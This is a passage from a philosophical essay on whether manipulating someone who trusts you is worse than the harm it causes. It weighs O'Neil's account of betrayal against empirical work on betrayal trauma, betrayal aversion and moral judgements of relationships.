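The adviser can foresee most of this. He knows that the woman hasn't questioned a recommendation for years, and he may know about the drawer. When he rings her, he knowingly exposes her to a much larger expected loss than the stranger does, about seven or eight times as large. A defender of the harm-only view can therefore blame him much more, even if she is short of money that week and turns him down.

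The view need only assume that people are more to blame for a wrong the more harm they could foresee it causing, not that the adviser is seven or eight times as blameworthy. This assumption also gives sensible results for people who don't know that they are trusted. Suppose the adviser's new colleague rings the woman and tries the same trick, unaware that she believes anything the firm tells her. He is to blame for the trick, but less so for the extra risk, unless he ought to have known about it. A stranger whose script worked 60% of the time would be nearly as bad as the adviser, or just as bad if his victims also left their papers unread.

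There may be a further reason to treat the adviser harshly. Sperber and colleagues suggest that most communication is honest partly because vigilant listeners make lying worthwhile less often. In 2013 Sperber defended the importance of vigilance against the philosopher Kourken Michaelian, who had questioned the basis of the theory. If Sperber is right, people whom nobody checks have less to keep them honest, and the threat of severe blame could make up for some of the missing vigilance. Cicero's argument about offences that are hard to guard against also supports harsher treatment. But a reason to punish the adviser more need not be a reason to think he acted worse.

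### The pain of being betrayed

The woman might say that losing the money hurts less than having been manipulated by her own adviser. Barrett lists anger, humiliation, sadness, confusion and loneliness among the feelings of people who have been betrayed, and says they can remain intense for many years. A defender of the harm-only view will want to count these feelings as harm, and there is some evidence that harm from a trusted person has worse psychological effects.

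Much of the evidence comes from research on betrayal trauma theory, which the psychologist Jennifer Freyd developed in the 1990s. Bernstein and Freyd (2014) write in *Trauma at Home* that the closer and more necessary the victim's relationship with the perpetrator, the greater the betrayal. The theory is mainly about awareness and memory rather than pain. A child who recognised that a parent was betraying her might pull away and lose the care she needs to survive, so it can be safer for her not to notice the betrayal, or to forget it. Freyd calls this "betrayal blindness". Bernstein and Freyd cite a 2001 study in which survivors were more likely to report having once forgotten their abuse if the abuser was a caregiver, even after controlling for the age at which it began and how long it lasted. This evidence consists of people's own reports about their memories.

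Later studies have looked more directly at symptoms. *The Role of Cumulative Trauma, Betrayal, and Appraisals in Understanding Trauma Symptomatology*, which Freyd co-wrote, is a study of 273 college students who had lived through at least one traumatic event. Those who reported more kinds of trauma had more symptoms of depression, dissociation (feeling cut off from one's memories, surroundings or self) and post-traumatic stress. Traumas involving someone close contributed most to these symptoms.

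Huang, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood sexual abuse and dissociation*, found a similar pattern in two Chinese-speaking samples. Among 376 users of community health services, people sexually abused as children by someone close to them reported an average of 2.06 dissociative symptoms, compared with 1.14 for those abused by someone else and 0.93 for those not abused. Only those abused by someone close differed significantly from those not abused, and the same was true in a sample of 91 people seeking treatment. But Huang and colleagues don't report directly testing whether the two abused groups differed. They also controlled only for age and gender, and someone close to a child may be able to abuse the child more often and for longer.

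Jańczak, Gagliardini and colleagues (2026) found in *Betrayal trauma and adult mental health* that, among 209 Polish adults, betrayal trauma in adulthood was more strongly associated with depression than betrayal trauma in childhood. Neither had a significant direct association with depression once the model included dissociation and difficulty understanding what oneself and others think and feel. That fits the idea that betrayal causes harm through these two processes, but the researchers measured everything at one time, so they can't show what caused what.

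Devilly and Ciorciari (2007), in *Conclusions in science when theory and data collide*, found little evidence for the theory. They tried twice to replicate experiments in which people who dissociate a lot remembered trauma words and neutral words differently from people who dissociate little, and both attempts failed. These failures count against the theory's account of memory more than against the link between closeness and symptoms.

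Even that link is weak evidence about the adviser. These studies concern abuse and other traumas, and being sold useless insurance is seldom traumatic. They also tend to measure betrayal by how close the perpetrator was to the victim, but closeness can also involve dependence, repeated contact and the loss of someone the victim loved. We can reasonably conclude that being harmed by someone close often hurts more, but the studies don't show how much of the extra pain comes from the thought of having been betrayed.

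### Whether the pain presupposes a wrong

One could object to counting this pain at all. The woman is in pain because she thinks the adviser wronged her in a way the stranger could not have. If she is right, he did commit a further wrong, and the harm-only view is false. That view is supposed to explain why the adviser's call was worse by pointing to its effects, but her pain seems to be a response to the call already being worse, so the explanation would be circular.

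The reply is that a mistaken belief can hurt too, as Jackson's imagined betrayals do. Barrett describes people who feel betrayed by someone who says that there was never any expectation of loyalty or trust and that it was all a misunderstanding. O'Neil rejects the harm-only view, but his account of trust supports this reply. He argues that trusting people can make us ready to feel betrayed because we see them as having obligations to us through some dealing or relationship, and that explaining this readiness doesn't yet explain how trust can actually be betrayed. So the woman's pain requires her to believe that the adviser wronged her further, but the reasoning isn't circular because the belief need not be true.

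This reply commits defenders of the harm-only view to saying that the woman is making a mistake, and presumably that she would hurt less if she saw it. They also have to explain why the adviser is responsible for pain that rests on a mistake. If a man sells his house and his neighbour is upset because he wrongly thinks he was promised first refusal, the seller has done nothing wrong. But the adviser is already wronging the woman by tricking her, and he can foresee how she will react. Similarly, a burglar who knows that his victim will wrongly think her house is cursed is responsible for her terror as well as for the theft. This seems enough to let the harm-only view count the woman's pain.

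In any case, not all of her pain depends on the disputed belief. She may be ashamed of having been fooled, worried about every other paper she has signed, and sad to lose someone she liked talking to. She could feel all this without thinking that the adviser committed a second wrong, so the objection doesn't apply to it. Suppose we value the pain that does depend on the belief at 400 euros. It would add 240 euros (0.60 × 400) to the adviser's expected loss. If the objection succeeded, the harm-only view could no longer count the 240 euros, but it could still count the 1,500.

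The objection matters more where no money is involved. If a close friend invents an illness to get someone to cancel a holiday, hurt feelings may be most of the harm. It would be hard to explain why the friend did worse than an acquaintance who told the same lie on a view that could not count those feelings.

Pain is also a poor measure of how much harm the trust added. The woman feels betrayed only if she finds out about the manipulation, and the more she trusts her adviser, the less likely she is to find out. A client who never finds out doesn't feel betrayed, but may lose the most.

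## Holding the harm equal to see whether any wrong is left

The adviser's call was more likely to cause harm than the stranger's, so people who judge him more harshly may be responding only to the harm. To check this, we can change the case so that both calls have exactly the same effects, then ask whether the adviser still did something worse. If he did, the harm-only view is false.

In the original case, the woman loses the same sum in both calls. A fair comparison also has to match the odds that each trick works, any later sales and the pain of finding out. That is hard to do in a single case, so we need several.

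### Four versions of the call

In each version, the stranger's call goes exactly as the adviser's does.

- The failed call: the woman is short of money that week and says no. She never learns that the deadline was a lie.
- The refunded plan: she buys the plan, but the insurer refunds anyone who turns out to be covered already. She notices neither the refund nor the lie.
- The useful plan: the plan covers something her present policy leaves out, and it is worth more to her than it costs. The deadline is still a lie.
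- The wary client: she checks what her adviser tells her as closely as she would check a stranger's word, and he knows it. She sees that she is covered already, supposes that he overlooked this, and says no.

For the refunded plan and the useful plan, we also have to specify what the callers knew. If they expected her to lose 2,000 euros, they put her money at risk and she was lucky not to lose it. To rule this out, suppose in the first case that both men know about the refund and earn a bonus for every sale, and in the second that both know she needs the plan and invent the deadline because she puts things off.

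The wary client may read every contract twice because her mother taught her to, while still expecting her adviser to be honest. Or she may check because she thinks he is a cheat, in which case she doesn't trust him. O'Neil points out that a client who distrusts her adviser can still suffer a "fiduciary betrayal", a breach of the duties that come with managing someone else's affairs, but not a betrayal of trust. If the adviser wronged the suspicious client more than the stranger did, that would be because of his position, since she doesn't trust him. To test whether trust makes a difference, we need the client who trusts him and checks anyway.

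The useful plan is a particular problem for the harm-only view. Suppose the plan is worth 500 euros more to her than it costs, and the adviser's lie works 60% of the time and the stranger's 10%, as before. On average, the adviser's lie then gains her 300 euros and the stranger's gains her 50. If trust matters only through its effects, the adviser's lie seems to be the better of the two, which few people will accept. Defenders of the view can avoid this conclusion by counting only harms, but then they must judge the two lies equal, which many people will also find hard to accept.

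### A complaint without a loss

O'Neil argues that trust does more than add to the harm. In his laptop example, the owner lost work she hadn't backed up because she trusted the thief. But suppose she trusts the thief and still backs up her work every night out of habit. The theft then harms her exactly as much as it would if a stranger had taken the laptop, and she can still say "I trusted you". O'Neil thinks this complaint makes sense even when the person risked nothing by trusting.

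O'Neil supports this with a comparison to friendship. Stealing from a friend violates his property rights, as stealing from anyone would, but it is also disloyal. O'Neil says we would not be satisfied with an account on which wronging a friend is just more serious than wronging a stranger, even if the account allowed that such wrongs are worse in themselves and not only more devastating. We think wronging a friend involves a further violation, and he believes the same is true of trust.

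The complaint "I trusted you" may also mean "you knew I wouldn't check", which is a complaint about being an easy target, or "I was a fool". Neither reading fits the owner who backed up her work or the wary client who checked. If the complaint still seems fair in their cases, it must be about something else.

The truster's complaint seems fair to me, though someone could reply that a complaint can make sense without being justified. A man who has lost at cards may complain intelligibly that luck owed him a win. O'Neil needs the truster's complaint to be justified, and his main evidence is that it seems justified to us.

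O'Neil's argument doesn't depend on whether the woman discovers the lie. An adviser who works hard to hide it shows that he wants to keep her good opinion, but O'Neil thinks he still insults her by failing to live up to that opinion. So in the refunded plan, where she feels no pain because she never finds out, O'Neil would still say that the adviser had betrayed her.

### Replies from the harm-only view

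A defender of the harm-only view can say that the adviser put more of her money at risk, even if nothing came of it. We blame a driver who takes a bend at twice the speed limit more than one who is slightly over it, even if both get home safely. This reply works well for the failed call, where only her shortage of money stopped him. It also works for the refunded plan and the useful plan if the callers didn't know how things would turn out.

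The reply fails if they did know, since she was then at no risk. It also fails for the wary client if the adviser knew she would check. But if he wrongly thought she would believe anything, he took what he thought was an excellent chance of cheating her, and the reply works again. Whether it works therefore depends largely on what he believed at the time.

Another reply is that the call shows what sort of man he is. Someone who lies to a client of eleven years will probably lie to his other clients, some of whom check nothing. This reply applies to the refunded plan and the wary client even if he knew the call would do no harm. It is less convincing for the useful plan. There he showed only that he will lie to clients for their own good, though he may be wrong next time about what is good for them.

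But the stranger has a character too, and may ring two hundred people a week. If what matters is how much damage each man will go on to do, the stranger could easily be worse. The adviser's call also seems no better if he retires that evening and never advises anyone again. The defender might answer that we blame people for the traits they reveal, whether or not they get another chance to act on them. But the adviser reveals that he is willing to lie to someone who trusts him. If that is a worse trait than being willing to lie to strangers, even in a man who will do no more damage, then trust matters apart from its effects.

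The broadest reply appeals to rules. Cicero complained that the faithless agent attacks a safeguard everyone shares, and a defender of the harm-only view can say that clients are much safer if advisers follow a strict rule against tricking them. The rule should not exempt harmless tricks, because advisers would then decide which tricks were harmless and would earn commission on the ones they misjudged. The adviser breaks this rule in all four versions, including the one with the useful plan.

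This gives us a good reason to have the rule, but it is less clear what it implies about the adviser. If the rule is only a useful policy, we may have reason to punish him as an example to others, but he did nothing worse than the stranger, which is the conclusion that seemed wrong. If breaking a rule that protects people who trust us is a wrong in itself, the adviser did something worse than the stranger, even though their calls had identical effects. Someone who says this has given up the harm-only view and disagrees with its opponents only about where the rule comes from.

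Finally, the defender can say that our judgement of the adviser is a habit. We learned to condemn betrayal from cases where it did damage, and we still condemn it where it does none. This reply covers all four versions because it explains why the adviser seems to have done worse when he didn't.

The same explanation could undermine judgements that defenders of the harm-only view may want to keep. Most of the tricks we learned to condemn in strangers also did damage. If habit explains our judgement of the adviser in the refunded plan, it could equally explain our judgement that the stranger wronged the woman at all, since she lost nothing to him either. It could explain why we condemn the lodger who reads his landlady's diary and puts it back. Defenders need not give up these other judgements, but to keep them while dismissing the one about the adviser, they need evidence that our reactions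 to betrayal in particular are unreliable.

### Air bags that kill

Some experiments appear to supply it. In 2003 Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff published work on products that cause the very harm people buy them to prevent. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, a later paper on measuring the dislike of betrayal, describes one of their experiments, in which participants chose between identical cars with different air bags. With one air bag, drivers in a serious crash had a 2% chance of dying. With the other they had a 1% chance, plus a 1 in 10,000 chance that the air bag itself would kill them as it opened. The second air bag's total risk was 1.01%, about half as much, but more than two-thirds of participants chose the first. They could compare the totals, because participants who chose between risks of 2% and 1.01% with no mention of a deadly air bag preferred the lower one. People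 made similar choices about smoke alarms and, less clearly, vaccines.

An air bag can't lie and owes nobody anything, so if people accept twice the risk of death to avoid "betrayal" by one, their dislike of betrayal doesn't depend on whether anyone has wronged them. Koehler and Gershoff, in *Safety First?*, found across five studies that the aversion shrinks when something weakens the emotional response. People minded less when the product failed to act than when it did the damage itself. They also minded less when they were choosing for somebody else, when they saw a picture of the risks, and when they saw pleasant images, which shouldn't affect the size of a wrong.

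Still, this supports the habit reply less than it seems to. Participants may have been thinking of the manufacturer, which does owe its customers a safe air bag. Many people also think that the difference between doing harm and failing to prevent it matters morally, so a reaction that depends on that difference need not be a mistake. And Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, accept that people often rely on moral rules of thumb but suggest that this one may be reasonable for safety products.

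Even if the choice of air bag is a mistake, it doesn't follow that we are mistaken about advisers. A fear of snakes can make someone jump at a coiled garden hose, but that isn't evidence that snakes are harmless.

Some people show the same aversion when considering vaccines. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) reports an experiment in which 888 US residents responded to written scenarios in March 2021. More than a third but less than half were averse to betrayal, and this lowered acceptance of vaccination by between 8% and 26%, depending on the scenario.

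### Trust games

Economists have looked for the same aversion between people, using real money. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, gave participants a choice between 10 dollars for certain and a gamble that paid either 15 or 8. They ran the gamble in three ways:

- In the trust game, an anonymous partner decided the result. The partner could take 15 dollars and leave the participant 15, or take 22 and leave 8.
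- In the second game, chance decided, but another person still received the 15 or the 22.
- In the third, chance decided and nobody else received anything.

The researchers asked how likely the 15 dollars would have to be before participants would take the gamble. A higher answer meant they liked the gamble less. Among the 145 participants, the average answer was 54% in the trust game (31 pairs), 32% in the game of chance with a second person (29 pairs), and 37% in the game without one (25 individuals). Someone who cared only about the expected money would have gambled at about 29%, which is also the share of partners who chose to leave 15 dollars.

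So people wanted much better odds from a partner than from chance, although the sums were identical. Someone who values every dollar alike and asks for a 54% chance of getting 15 dollars is treating 8 dollars from a partner who let him down as though it were about 4 dollars (0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4 is roughly 10, the sum he could have had for certain). Bohnet and Zeckhauser call the extra loss a betrayal cost.

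People in the experiment still cared about betrayal when the money was equal, but this doesn't prove that trust matters apart from harm. An experience that people would pay to avoid is a harm, so the result is compatible with the harm-only view. Two cases can match in money and still differ in harm, so the equal-harm test has to remove the experience of betrayal too, as the refunded plan does.

It's also doubtful that the partners betrayed anyone. The players were strangers who knew each other only by code number, played once and made no promises. If trust involves expecting people to honour a commitment, many participants may have relied on their partners without trusting them. They may have disliked something simpler, such as leaving the result to someone else. Bohnet and Zeckhauser consider this explanation, along with the effort of judging a stranger and the awkwardness of putting him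 on the spot. They favour betrayal as the explanation because employers in other experiments pay to punish workers who accept a generous wage and then slack off, which a dislike of losing control would not explain.

Later evidence is mixed. *Betrayal Aversion*, by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, again found that people are generally less willing to take a risk that depends on another person than one that depends on chance. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* (2006) puts the gap at 10 to 20 percent in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil. *Trust Games and Beyond*, a review of this research, describes a brain-imaging study by Jason Aimone and colleagues in which participants played 41 rounds against human partners and 41 against a computer that chose at random. A real person received the partner's money in both cases. Participants trusted the computer 63% of the time and people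 49% of the time, though the men accounted for the difference.

However, *What you don't know won't hurt you* warns that earlier differences might be partly due to other causes, such as people's dislike of losses. The review also cites contrary evidence from Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *How to explain risky choices in trust games*. They offered participants a trust game and an equivalent lottery, with 80% of partners trustworthy in one pool and 46% in another. They asked people whether they would take the gamble, whereas Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked what odds people would need. So the size of betrayal aversion, and perhaps its existence, may depend on how researchers ask the question.

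Some evidence suggests that disliking betrayal is useful. Aimone and Houser (2011), in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, found that groups with betrayal-averse members reciprocated more and made more profitable exchanges than groups without them. This helps explain why people would dislike betrayal, and why a strict rule against it might be worth keeping. It doesn't show that the dislike misleads us, because a useful reaction can also be accurate. Pain is useful, for example, and we usually feel it where we have been hurt.

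### Judgements about different relationships

Participants in trust games decide what to risk, but they don't say who did wrong. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) asked about wrongness directly in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*. First, 423 Americans, representative by age, race and gender, rated what 20 common relationships should provide, in categories including care, reciprocity (fair exchange between equals), hierarchy and mating. Then 1,320 other Americans each considered one of 10 relationships, such as siblings, close friends or strangers, and rated the wrongness of 12 everyday actions within it, such as seeing the other person crying and walking away.

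People's expectations of a relationship predicted how wrong they thought an action was. A statistical model that combined these expectations with how unusual each action was and how narrowly it damaged one kind of cooperation accounted for 63% of the variation in average wrongness. The expectations alone accounted for 30%, and unusualness alone for 8%. Social closeness, mutual dependence and blood relationship did not significantly predict wrongness. *Author Correction* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2024) fixed several reporting errors, none of which changed the conclusions.

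If this is right, people think the adviser's lie is worse because of what advisers should do for their clients, not because he and the woman have been close for eleven years. This fits accounts that tie trust to commitments, as well as other findings that closeness can make an act seem less wrong. According to *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, people accept cruel remarks about their weight from parents that they would not accept from colleagues.

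However, the study doesn't carry out the equal-harm test. Walking away from a crying friend probably hurts more than walking away from a crying stranger, so participants may have been judging the harm. None of the 10 relationships was between an adviser and a client, or even a seller and a customer. Of the expectations rated, reciprocity is probably the nearest match to those relationships, and there the prediction failed. Pairs of relationships with similar expectations about care, hierarchy or mating drew similar judgements about actions that damaged them, but for reciprocity the correlation was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Earp and colleagues suggest that they may have combined two kinds of reciprocity, strict exchange in business and mutual help between friends.

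Earp and colleagues also give an example that comes closer to holding the harm equal. A mother who could easily feed her hungry child but doesn't is highly blameworthy. A restaurant owner who doesn't feed a hungry person who can't pay usually isn't, though the hunger may be just as bad. But the example shows only that people may owe different things to different people, which is consistent with the harm-only view. It also differs from the case of the adviser and the stranger, who both owed the woman the truth about the deadline.

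Researchers could run a better test by describing the refunded plan to two groups, with the adviser as the caller for one and the stranger for the other. If people judged the two men alike, O'Neil's argument would be much weaker, because he relies on our finding the truster's complaint fair when she has lost nothing. If they judged the adviser more harshly, defenders of the harm-only view would have to call a very common judgement mistaken, which they already do. Neither result would show whether the adviser wronged her more, since most people could be wrong about it. Experiments can show which features of a case people respond to, but we then have to argue about whether those features matter.

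### One wrong made worse, or two

Suppose the adviser did do something worse in the refunded plan. We still have to choose between the aggravation view and the separate-wrong view.

Making the manipulation trivial doesn't help us choose between the two views. If the adviser invents a Friday deadline so that the woman will return a harmless form before he goes on holiday, the wrong seems small, since she would probably shrug if she found out. That fits the view that trust multiplies the wrong of the trick, because a tiny trick should still be a small wrong when it comes from him. It also fits the view that there is a second wrong, which could be small here because she was trusting him with very little.

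A case in which the manipulation itself isn't wrong would be more revealing. The example of the personal shopper who shows her client the expensive suits first comes closest, but it counts against the aggravation view only if the trick isn't wrong by default, and Gibert and Parmer disagree about whether it is.

Apologies don't settle the question either. If the adviser apologises for inventing the deadline, just as the stranger might, the woman can fairly answer that he has left something out. She may mean that he apologised too little for the lie, or that he has not apologised for something else.

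O'Neil would point out that we call stealing from a friend disloyal and don't say this of stealing from a stranger, which he takes to mark a further violation. But we also have a special word for killing one's father, and arguably a parricide commits one murder of an especially terrible kind. A defender of the aggravation view can say the same about "betrayal".

A rule about people who trust us, like Aquinas's rule about sacred places, would decide the matter if the adviser breaks it in the refunded plan and the stranger doesn't, even though neither call costs the woman anything.

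## What the further wrong would consist of

If the adviser did worse than the stranger even if both caused the same harm, anyone who holds this view has to explain what rule the adviser broke. O'Neil argues that a truster can complain without having lost anything, and he also tries to explain what the complaint is about. He first works out what kind of obligation a person would have to break to betray someone's trust, and then looks for one that fits.

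### The five conditions

O'Neil thinks that our concept of betrayal already settles this much. The obligation must be:

- Special: only the trusted party can break it, and he owes it only to the truster. The woman's sister may be furious with the adviser, but he didn't betray the sister's trust.
- Specific: it requires him to do the very thing she trusts him to do. Suppose you trust a friend to collect you from the station and she sends somebody else. You get home just as well, but she may still have betrayed your trust.
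- Exclusive: it requires nothing more than that. If you trust her to collect you but don't trust her near your purse, she wrongs you by taking the purse but doesn't betray your trust.
- Based on trust: if you never trusted her, there was no trust to betray.
- Based on knowledge: she has to know that you trust her.

He then asks whether such an obligation could be first-order, meaning that someone could break it without breaking any other kind of obligation. A second-order obligation is an obligation to respect another obligation, so breaking it always breaks the other one too. Friendship creates both a first-order obligation to spend time with our friends and a second-order obligation not to steal from them, because we already owe it to everybody not to steal.

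### Sara, Andy and the mice

O'Neil tests whether trust could create a first-order obligation by imagining that Andy signs up for a conference and relies on Sara to feed his lab mice while he is away. If nobody feeds them, they will die, which will set his dissertation back by at least two years. Sara knows that he is relying on her, but she has never encouraged him to, and feeding the mice isn't her job.

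Sara may have to do something because so much is at stake for Andy, but this is only the general duty to help people. The duty is not special to her, because Jonathan may have it too if he also knows about the mice and could help as easily, though nobody would say that he had betrayed Andy's trust if he didn't. It also doesn't require her to feed the mice herself, since she could find someone else to do it or warn Andy in time.

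Suppose Andy also trusts in Sara's goodwill. He expects her to feed the mice out of concern for him, and he would like them to be friends. Only Sara can show her own concern, and a warning might not show it, so an obligation to respond to this hope would be special and perhaps specific. But she has no such obligation, because they aren't friends yet and wanting her affection doesn't entitle him to it.

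An invitation to trust makes more difference. Sara tells Andy that she plans to feed the mice and that he should go to his conference. She thinks it very unlikely that she will change her mind, but she reserves the right to. If he goes, she owes him more than Jonathan does, and would have to take more trouble to protect him from loss. But she can still change her mind without wronging him, as long as she warns him in time or sends someone else. If she promises outright, she has to feed the mice, but she owes him this because she promised, and would owe it even if he had accepted the promise without trusting her.

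An invitation that stops short of a promise therefore creates an obligation that isn't specific, and a promise creates one that doesn't depend on trust. O'Neil concludes that trust can't create the obligation he is looking for where there was none before. Trust might still add a second-order obligation to respect the promise. Sara would then break two obligations by leaving the mice unfed, even if she gave a timely warning, because the second obligation takes its content from the first.

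The adviser is in the same position as Sara after her promise. He had undertaken to advise the woman honestly, and that undertaking bound him whether or not she trusted him. We need to know why her trust should place him under a second obligation.

### Trust as an honour

O'Neil considers two answers, both based on gratitude. The first treats trust as a gift. Parents may leave their irresponsible teenagers in charge of the house for a weekend, hoping that being trusted will make them more responsible. Philosophers call this "therapeutic trust". Because the parents choose to trust for the teenagers' benefit, their trust is a kind of favour, and wronging someone who has done you a favour is ungrateful.

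Suppose Andy decides to trust Sara in this way. She would be ungrateful if she broke her promise to feed the mice, but just as ungrateful if she took his car without permission. If ingratitude made the first a betrayal, the second would be one too, even if he had never trusted her with the car. So the obligation isn't exclusive. Therapeutic trust is also unusual, and the woman didn't trust her adviser in order to improve him.

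The second answer treats trust as an honour. Most people who trust someone expect that person to behave well, and O'Neil thinks this expectation honours the person because it can't simply be chosen. To honour the adviser, the woman must regard him as having an obligation to her and expect him to respect it because of a reliable disposition rather than luck. O'Neil borrows an example from the philosopher Jason D'Cruz. If you think the babysitter would neglect the child if her friends came round, you don't really trust her, even if you think they are unlikely to come.

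We owe less for an honour than for a gift. We needn't give anything in return, but we should live up to the good opinion the honour expresses. This obligation covers only what the opinion is about. If your employer hired you for your talent and you know that she doesn't think highly of your work ethic, you don't fail to live up to her opinion by slacking off. So the honour meets the exclusivity condition, unlike the gift.

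On O'Neil's account, people betray trust when they know that someone expects them to respect an obligation to her, and they break it and so fail to live up to the honour of being trusted. They have to know because failing to live up to an honour is an insult only if you know you have been given it. This is more lenient than Bennett's view that we can be responsible for meeting trust that we should have noticed. On O'Neil's account, an adviser so careless that he has no idea his clients trust him couldn't betray them.

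The adviser who rang the woman knew that she trusted him. He broke his undertaking and failed to live up to her opinion of him as soon as he told her about the deadline, whatever she did next. So O'Neil can say that the adviser betrayed her even if she was short of money, got a refund, needed the plan or read the contract twice.

Strangers can betray trust too. O'Neil describes someone who trusts a stranger at an airport not to run off with her luggage while she goes to the bathroom. If the stranger knows this, stealing the luggage could betray her trust. The caller selling insurance is less likely to have betrayed anyone, because the woman could believe in the deadline without any opinion of his honesty. But if he could tell that she thought he was honest, he failed to live up to her opinion of him. The adviser would still have broken an undertaking to look after her interests, which the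 caller never gave.

### When there was no prior obligation

It follows that the manipulator betrayed the truster's trust only if he broke an obligation he already had to her, however much she trusted him. Her believing that he had one is not enough. O'Neil says that if she is mistaken, her trust does not create the obligation. So before asking whether he betrayed her, we have to establish what he owed her independently of her trust.

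Suppose Gibert is right that the saleswoman who shows a customer the expensive suits first infringes none of his rights. Even if he naively trusts her to have his interests at heart, she doesn't betray him. The personal shopper does betray her client by using the same trick, because she agreed to help him buy clothes cheaply. Gibert could accept this, since her agreement creates the prior obligation.

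Cases between friends are harder because friends seldom spell out what they owe each other. Suppose a man gets an old friend to lend him a tent by praising the friend's generosity in front of other people. If friends owe each other straightforward requests, he betrayed his friend's trust, but if they don't, the friend may feel used but can't claim betrayal. We can't determine from O'Neil's account whether friends owe each other this.

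### Doubts about the honour

O'Neil has in mind the familiar feeling that someone has treated our good opinion of them as worthless, though the account sounds odd because few clients would say that they were honouring their adviser.

A bigger difficulty is that some trusters are too young to hold the opinion the account requires. A three-year-old trusts her father to come back when he says he will. If he lies to her to avoid an argument, we might well say that he betrayed her trust. But she probably doesn't believe that he has an obligation to her and is reliably disposed to respect it. O'Neil could say that the father wronged her only in other ways, but she seems a clearer victim of betrayal than most clients.

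Failing to live up to an honour may also not be serious enough. Many people think betrayal is among the worst things we can do to each other, and ingratitude for a good opinion seems a much smaller fault. O'Neil can reply that betrayals are often serious because the broken promise was important or the harm was great. This is plausible, but it makes the further wrong rather small where there is no harm. The adviser who knew about the refund would have done worse than the stranger, though perhaps not much worse.

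O'Neil also thinks that respecting an obligation constrains how we deliberate, so that we should give no weight to at least a range of reasons against doing what we owe. Sara could wrong Andy by weighing up how inconvenient it is to feed the mice, even if she goes on to feed them. By the same reasoning, an adviser who thinks seriously about inventing a deadline, and then decides to tell the truth, has already failed to live up to his client's trust. That seems too harsh, since most people would say that he lived up to it by telling the truth. But the rest of the account doesn't depend on this requirement, so we could drop it and agree with them.

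### Trust that nobody asked for

Sometimes people don't want to be trusted. Suppose a man tells his brother's widow not to rely on him about money, but she goes on believing whatever he tells her. He then lies to her about the interest on a loan. On O'Neil's account, he can't defend himself by saying he never asked her to trust him. He already owed her the truth, and someone under such a prior obligation can't decline the honour of being trusted.

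This seems to let the widow put him under an obligation against his will. O'Neil replies, first, that she can't decide to trust him, so she isn't subjecting him to her will, and second, that her trust doesn't require anything of him that he didn't already owe her. The second reply is more convincing, because he can avoid betraying her simply by not lying. If he had only given her bad advice after warning her that he knew nothing about money, he might have broken no obligation, and then he wouldn't have betrayed her.

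People can also trust someone to do something he never owed them. Kirton, in *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security*, describes two people in a casual sexual relationship who agree that neither has to be faithful. One of them may still feel betrayed when the other sees somebody else. On O'Neil's account, that person has no complaint of betrayal because neither owed the other fidelity.

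Kirton also discusses a patient of the psychiatrist Abram Kardiner, a navy veteran whose ship sank. The rescuers followed the normal procedure, taking the officers off the lifeboats first and leaving the men on the raft in the water for another six or seven hours. Some of them drowned. The veteran knew the procedure but was horrified to learn that his own side thought him expendable. If the procedure settled what his rescuers owed him, they didn't betray him. But one could argue that they owed the men a fairer rescue whatever the procedure was, in which case they may have betrayed him.

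Kirton thinks that such people feel betrayed because they have learned that they matter to someone only as a means. This could also explain the insult that O'Neil describes, and it fits the case of the three-year-old better than the idea of an honour does. But Kirton is explaining a feeling rather than a wrong. Even if the adviser showed the woman that she mattered to him only for her money, the stranger showed her the same, so this doesn't explain why it was wrong of the adviser in particular.

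### Betraying trust and abusing it

O'Neil's 2017 account leaves out a related wrong, the abuse of trust. People betray trust by failing to do what someone trusts them to do, and they abuse it by using it to wrong that person. In 2012, O'Neil explained both as failures of gratitude for trust, but thought that they violate different demands. He also thought that only abuse helps to explain what is special about some forms of deceit. Lying abuses trust, and so does any other deceit through communication.

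Lying is a good example because, according to Simpson's *Lying, Liars and Language* (1992), a liar does more than speak untruthfully. He also openly presents himself as sincere and so invites the listener's trust, whether or not he gets it. In one example, Alice and Bruce know that Clive is listening, so Alice tells Bruce that there are no police on the road, though both know there are. They mean to deceive Clive, but Simpson says Alice hasn't lied to him, because she never invited him to take her word for it.

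Suppose the adviser had instead put an unsigned leaflet with the false deadline through the woman's letterbox. She might have believed it, but not because she trusted him. He would still have betrayed her trust, since she trusted him not to trick her, but he wouldn't have used it to deceive her. Manipulators can commit either wrong without the other, or neither, as these cases show.

| | Betrays her trust | Does not betray her trust |
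|---|---|---|
| **Abuses her trust** | Her adviser tells her that the offer closes at midnight, counting on her to take his word for it. | Her brother-in-law sells burglar alarms. She trusts his figures but expects him to try anything for a sale. At bedtime he gives her an accurate but irrelevant figure about burglaries to frighten her into buying one. |
| **Does not abuse her trust** | Her adviser puts an unsigned leaflet with the false deadline through her letterbox. | A salesman she doesn't trust rings nine times in one evening, until she buys something to make him stop. |

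The brother-in-law gives her an accurate figure, which is all she trusts him to do. But the figure frightens her only because she trusts him to get figures right, so he uses her trust to manipulate her. People often trust someone's facts without trusting his motives, so her trust need not extend to how he uses his figures. If it did, he would also have betrayed her.

The distinction between abusing trust and betraying it also helps with the client who trusts her adviser but checks everything he tells her. If he lies to her knowing that she will check, he can hardly be counting on her trust to make the lie work, so it is doubtful that he abuses her trust, though he still betrays it.

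### Loyalty

*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* offers a narrower account, starting from the claim that most philosophers treat every breach of trust as a betrayal, although Baier wrote that trust can be betrayed "or at least let down". Suppose an author agrees to send a journal editor a paper by a certain date and fails to write it. The editor may be annoyed and even resentful, but it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed. He might reasonably feel betrayed if the author wrote the paper and sent it to a rival journal.

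On this account, trusting someone is relying on them to do their part in a joint enterprise, which can be anything from a football match to a marriage. They let us down if they don't do it. They betray us only if the enterprise requires loyalty, in the sense of taking our side against others, and they are disloyal. A getaway driver who doesn't bring the car to a bank robbery lets the rest of the gang down, but if she tells the police about the plan, she betrays them. A passer-by who promises the gang to keep quiet and then tells the police breaks his word, but he doesn't betray them because he was never one of them.

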